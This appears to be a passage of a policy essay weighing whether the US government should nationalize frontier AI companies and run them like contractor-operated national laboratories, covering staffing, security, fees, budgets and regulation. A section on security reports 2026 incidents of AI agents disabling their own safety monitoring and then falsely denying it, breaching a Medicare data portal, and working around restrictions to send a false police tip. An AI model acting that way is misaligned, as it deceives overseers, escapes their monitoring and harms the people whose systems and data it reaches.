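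The best-known proposal doesn't specify who would operate the project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. They wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and to give the project's supplies a high defense priority. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would need "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Such contracts could mean hiring a company to run a government laboratory, or only buying its services.

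Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study for the security firm Gladstone AI, come closer to the national laboratory model. After interviewing over 100 specialists, they concluded that if a single department oversaw the project, that department would probably have to be the Department of Energy. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed doubted that the government could run the project well day to day, so Harris and Harris wanted AI companies to do the technical work under government supervision. In a footnote, they suggest that the department could sponsor a consortium of FFRDCs to oversee the project, but not to build the models.

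Other proposals assume more direct control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project the government controls directly, without taking a position on whether that would be wise. Its organizational chart shows how warnings would reach a board and safety teams but leaves out who would employ the researchers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership with allies and companies. The partnership would do its largest training runs at a single site.

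Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want to turn the two companies into something "akin to national labs." But they describe government agencies with civil service pay, which is the government-owned, government-operated (GOGO) model, while most of the national laboratories whose record they praise are contractor-operated. The condition in their title has also not been met, since Anthropic completed the largest stock market debut on record in November 2026.

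Some authors expect the government to gain control in stages instead. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a progression from mandatory reporting, to conditions on training and release, to secure facilities and guaranteed government access. Companies would stay privately owned, much like defense contractors, unless a crisis led to an outright takeover. Under this arrangement, the government would not need a laboratory operator.

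A 2025 workshop asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts how likely a government-led project was. They gave it a 34 percent chance of building the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that somebody in the United States builds one by 2035. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), the 34 percent consisted of:

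- 14 percent for a government-led consortium of laboratories;
- 9 percent for a single private contractor;
- 4 percent for a government laboratory;
- 4 percent for a company nationalized partway through the work;
- 3 percent for a company that the government legally compels to build the system.

A contractor-operated laboratory could fit more than one of these categories, so it has no separate estimate. The participants were also very unsure, with an average range of 11 to 61 percent for the total.

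### The premises of the case

The argument for running a nationalized developer like Los Alamos depends on four premises:

1. The government can own the sites, chips and models while a private operator keeps the staff.
2. Security would improve.
3. Public purpose would replace profit.
4. The government could replace bad managers without losing the laboratory.

### Owning the computers and keeping the staff

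The government could own data centers as easily as it owns plutonium buildings. But buying an AI company might not give it the computers, because AI companies rent much of their computing. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A government that took over the company would inherit contracts like these. It would also own the model weights, but these are harder to secure than a reactor because a thief can copy them without taking the original.

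Keeping the staff would be harder. Nearly everyone at Los Alamos and Sandia stayed when the operator changed, but AI researchers have many more places to work than warhead designers do. The economist Sebastien Laye observed in the Washington Examiner (*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, 2025) that nearly all leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Researchers have left one developer to start another, and a takeover could give more of them a reason to leave.

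The government might try to remove the alternatives to a nationalized lab. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of supplies needed for national defense. In principle, the government could take so much computing power that nobody else in the country could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, and researchers could still move abroad or quit.

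### Theft, misbehaving models and late reporting

The security argument for nationalization is strongest for theft. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Former special forces operators who toured a data center with them described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Much of the supporting detail is secret, so outsiders can't check these claims. But a government laboratory would have better access to intelligence about foreign spies, and more experience with guards and classified networks.

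Tighter security would also make it harder to keep the staff. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier developers are Chinese nationals. Few of them could get a security clearance, so a fully classified laboratory would exclude many of the people whose skills the government wanted when it took over the company.

The models are another source of risk, and both leading companies had trouble containing theirs in 2026. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn until September that one agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions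 as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

Anthropic disclosed similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

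The nuclear laboratories have been slow to report failures too, as when hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000. Comparing incident counts would be meaningless because the companies and the laboratories count very different things. But neither record suggests that a new owner would make people report bad news promptly.

A classified network with no internet connection would have prevented many of the 2026 incidents, but a company can make that change without being nationalized. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models with no live connection. Guards and clearances do not stop a model from deceiving its authorized users. Outsiders might also hear less about such failures at a secret laboratory, since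 the companies published many of these cases themselves.

### What would replace profit

A laboratory without customers and shareholders to satisfy could delay a dangerous model or work on unprofitable problems. Schneier and Sanders hope that public ownership would also stop rival companies from duplicating huge training runs.

But the government has its own reasons to hurry. The US-China commission wanted a program dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, so the program it proposed could replace a commercial race with a military one. The workshop participants estimated a 46 percent chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control a successful government project.

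An operator would also have little power to refuse a military use. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act and then labeled the company a supply chain risk (jhallard, *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*). A private company can turn down a customer and accept the consequences, but a national laboratory's sponsor sets its mission, and an operator that rejected that mission could lose the contract. This would remove one check on how the government uses AI, though people who trust elected officials more than executives may see that as an advantage.

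Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a partial remedy in which Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block new training runs. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Staff could also object anonymously through a representative, in a process meant to resolve the dispute rather than just record it. These protections would matter more than whether the researchers worked for a contractor or a government agency.

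Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, questions whether national ownership would be fair to the rest of the world. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has everything). If every American had an equal stake in a nationalized project and foreigners had none, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with Bostrom's rough estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership. This comparison assumes that the United States would share none of the benefits with other countries, which is possible but not certain.

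### Replacing the managers

A sponsor can change operators only if the staff accept the new managers. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within a week. A sponsor that dismissed a popular operator could face the same threat, and it would have few qualified replacements to choose from. The assumption that a sponsor can replace the operator is therefore weaker for an AI developer than it was for Los Alamos, and even there a new operator did not reliably fix the problems.

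### Who would hold the contract

The former company would be the obvious operator, because its managers know the models and the staff. But if its owners kept any other AI business, that business would compete with the laboratory for researchers and inventions. A rival developer would have the same conflict of interest and could also see a competitor's secrets. A university or a nonprofit such as Battelle would have no competing model, but also no experience training one at this scale.

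Britain's takeover of the Atomic Weapons Establishment suggests another way. The government could buy the AI company, keep it as a separate employer and appoint a new board. The staff and supply contracts would stay in one organization, which could keep setting its own pay. The drawback is the loss of private management.

### What would happen to the products

Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A laboratory that sold coding agents trained on government computers and data would arguably break the rule against FFRDCs competing with private firms, although that rule is mainly about federal contracts. The government could avoid the rule by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory without designating it an FFRDC, as it does at the Pantex weapons plant. But rival companies would still object to competing with a government-funded laboratory.

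Closing the commercial business would cut off its customers and leave taxpayers to fund all the work. Schneier and Sanders propose splitting each company into a public laboratory that develops the models and local or regional utilities that run the data centers and charge for their use. Harris and Harris propose selling models that are safe to release and passing the profits to the original investors, who would have a reason to keep funding the work. That could save public money, but it would also bring back the profit motive and the pressure to declare models safe so that they could be sold.

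### Fees and salaries in place of shares

Livermore's operator earns a total fee of about 2.8 percent of the laboratory's Energy Department funding. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $17.6 billion, or $70 billion a year at that rate. At the same percentage, a contractor operating Anthropic would earn about $2 billion a year.

That would be a poor exchange for the company's current owners. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so $2 billion a year would be a return of about 0.1 percent. The government would have to buy the owners out separately, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

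Researchers would lose the chance to get rich from their shares. Suppose 1,000 of them each wanted $2 million a year more than the government would ordinarily reimburse. Paying that $2 billion would use up the operator's entire fee, but if the government reimbursed it, the laboratory's costs would rise by only about 3 percent. Congress could afford to allow this, but the obstacle is political, because thousands of other scientists at government laboratories would earn far less. Schneier and Sanders reject such high pay and would let dissatisfied researchers quit. That is fair to taxpayers, but the government could end up owning a laboratory without its best people.

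Losing shares would have one benefit for safety, since researchers would no longer profit personally from an early release.

### Budgets and the scale of spending

These figures differ in kind, but they show how far an AI developer would exceed anything the contractor-operated laboratories have handled:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research and development at all 41 FFRDCs, fiscal year 2025 | $31.8 billion |
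| Anthropic's operating costs for a year, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | About $70 billion |
| Ten years of Energy Department management and operating contracts, from GAO's 2019 review | About $193 billion |
| Infrastructure spending that Harris and Harris expected from the largest cloud companies in 2025 | $300 billion |
| Future spending commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 | About $895 billion |

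Anthropic's commitments, which Fortune reported from a securities filing, equal about 28 years of research spending at all the FFRDCs combined. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the commitments cover many years and much of the computing will serve customers rather than research. But the company's ordinary costs for one year are still more than twice what the FFRDCs together spend on research annually.

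The timing of government money would be a problem as well as the amount. Schneier and Sanders point out that a frontier model loses most of its commercial value within months. The weapons laboratories have waited months for Congress to approve a transfer between budget lines, and an AI developer could not wait that long. Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" funding, which doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year. Unspent money would then help the laboratory through a late budget, but the laboratory still could not spend money that Congress had yet to provide.

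Congress could approve a total computing budget and let the operator choose the experiments, much as the national laboratories now choose their own small research projects. Large training runs would need separate safety approval. That would slow the work, but being able to stop a dangerous run is one of the main reasons to put the government in charge.

### Lockwood's objection to publicly built AI

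Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that advocates of public AI underestimate how hard it is to hire people. He was responding to a 2024 proposal for the government to build its own AI, from computing to applications. The proposal relied on finding affordable staff who believed in the mission. Lockwood replied that no such group exists in AI, and that experts will keep leaving government until it offers competitive pay, a compelling mission and a culture that supports the best performers.

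Lockwood prefers the Energy Department's supercomputing program, where contractors run the laboratories and companies build the machines. Lockwood argues that absorbing the laboratories into the government would slow them down by adding rules and oversight. This is the opinion of an industry insider who disclaims expertise in both AI and policy. But pay restrictions and approval requirements grew at the laboratories in earlier decades, which shows that such rules can spread even to contractors.

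The argument supports contractor operation over a government-run laboratory, but not nationalization itself, because the supercomputing program works by buying from successful companies and a takeover could eliminate one of them.

### A government-run laboratory or regulated companies

| | Contractor-run laboratory | Government-run laboratory | Regulated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer of the researchers | The operator | An agency | The companies |
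| Main limit on pay | What the government will reimburse | The federal pay scale, unless Congress makes an exception | What each company can afford |
| Who pays for computing | Mostly taxpayers | Mostly taxpayers | Investors and customers |
| Who can stop a training run | The sponsor | The agency | The company, unless a law gives the government that power |

A government-run laboratory would have a simpler chain of responsibility and no operator with a separate financial interest. It would also have the most trouble hiring, unless Congress exempted it from ordinary federal pay rules. That exemption would remove much of its disadvantage compared with a contractor.

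Regulation would leave the staff and investors in place. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one version, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require companies to submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. The department would also have to suggest ways of controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, or about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate. The ban on releasing an untested model would probably matter more to a company than the fine.

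The government has already controlled a release without owning the developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the wider system that resulted. The Cairo Review found it unclear who had authority to decide whether a model could be released. A law could settle that question and would cost much less than a takeover.

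Opponents of state control worry that regulation would lead to more state control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* describes demands for central management as a recurring response to new technology. Bostrom accepts regulation but would have the government promise never to seize AI companies, so that people around the world would feel safe investing in them. Such a promise would protect investors, but the government would give up seizure as a last resort in an emergency.

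Regulators would still depend on companies for much of their information. Harris and Harris repeatedly heard that some developers carefully filter what they tell the government, and recommend letting officials speak directly with technical staff. Government ownership alone would not solve this problem. The government owned Y-12 but still learned late about the cost increase there.
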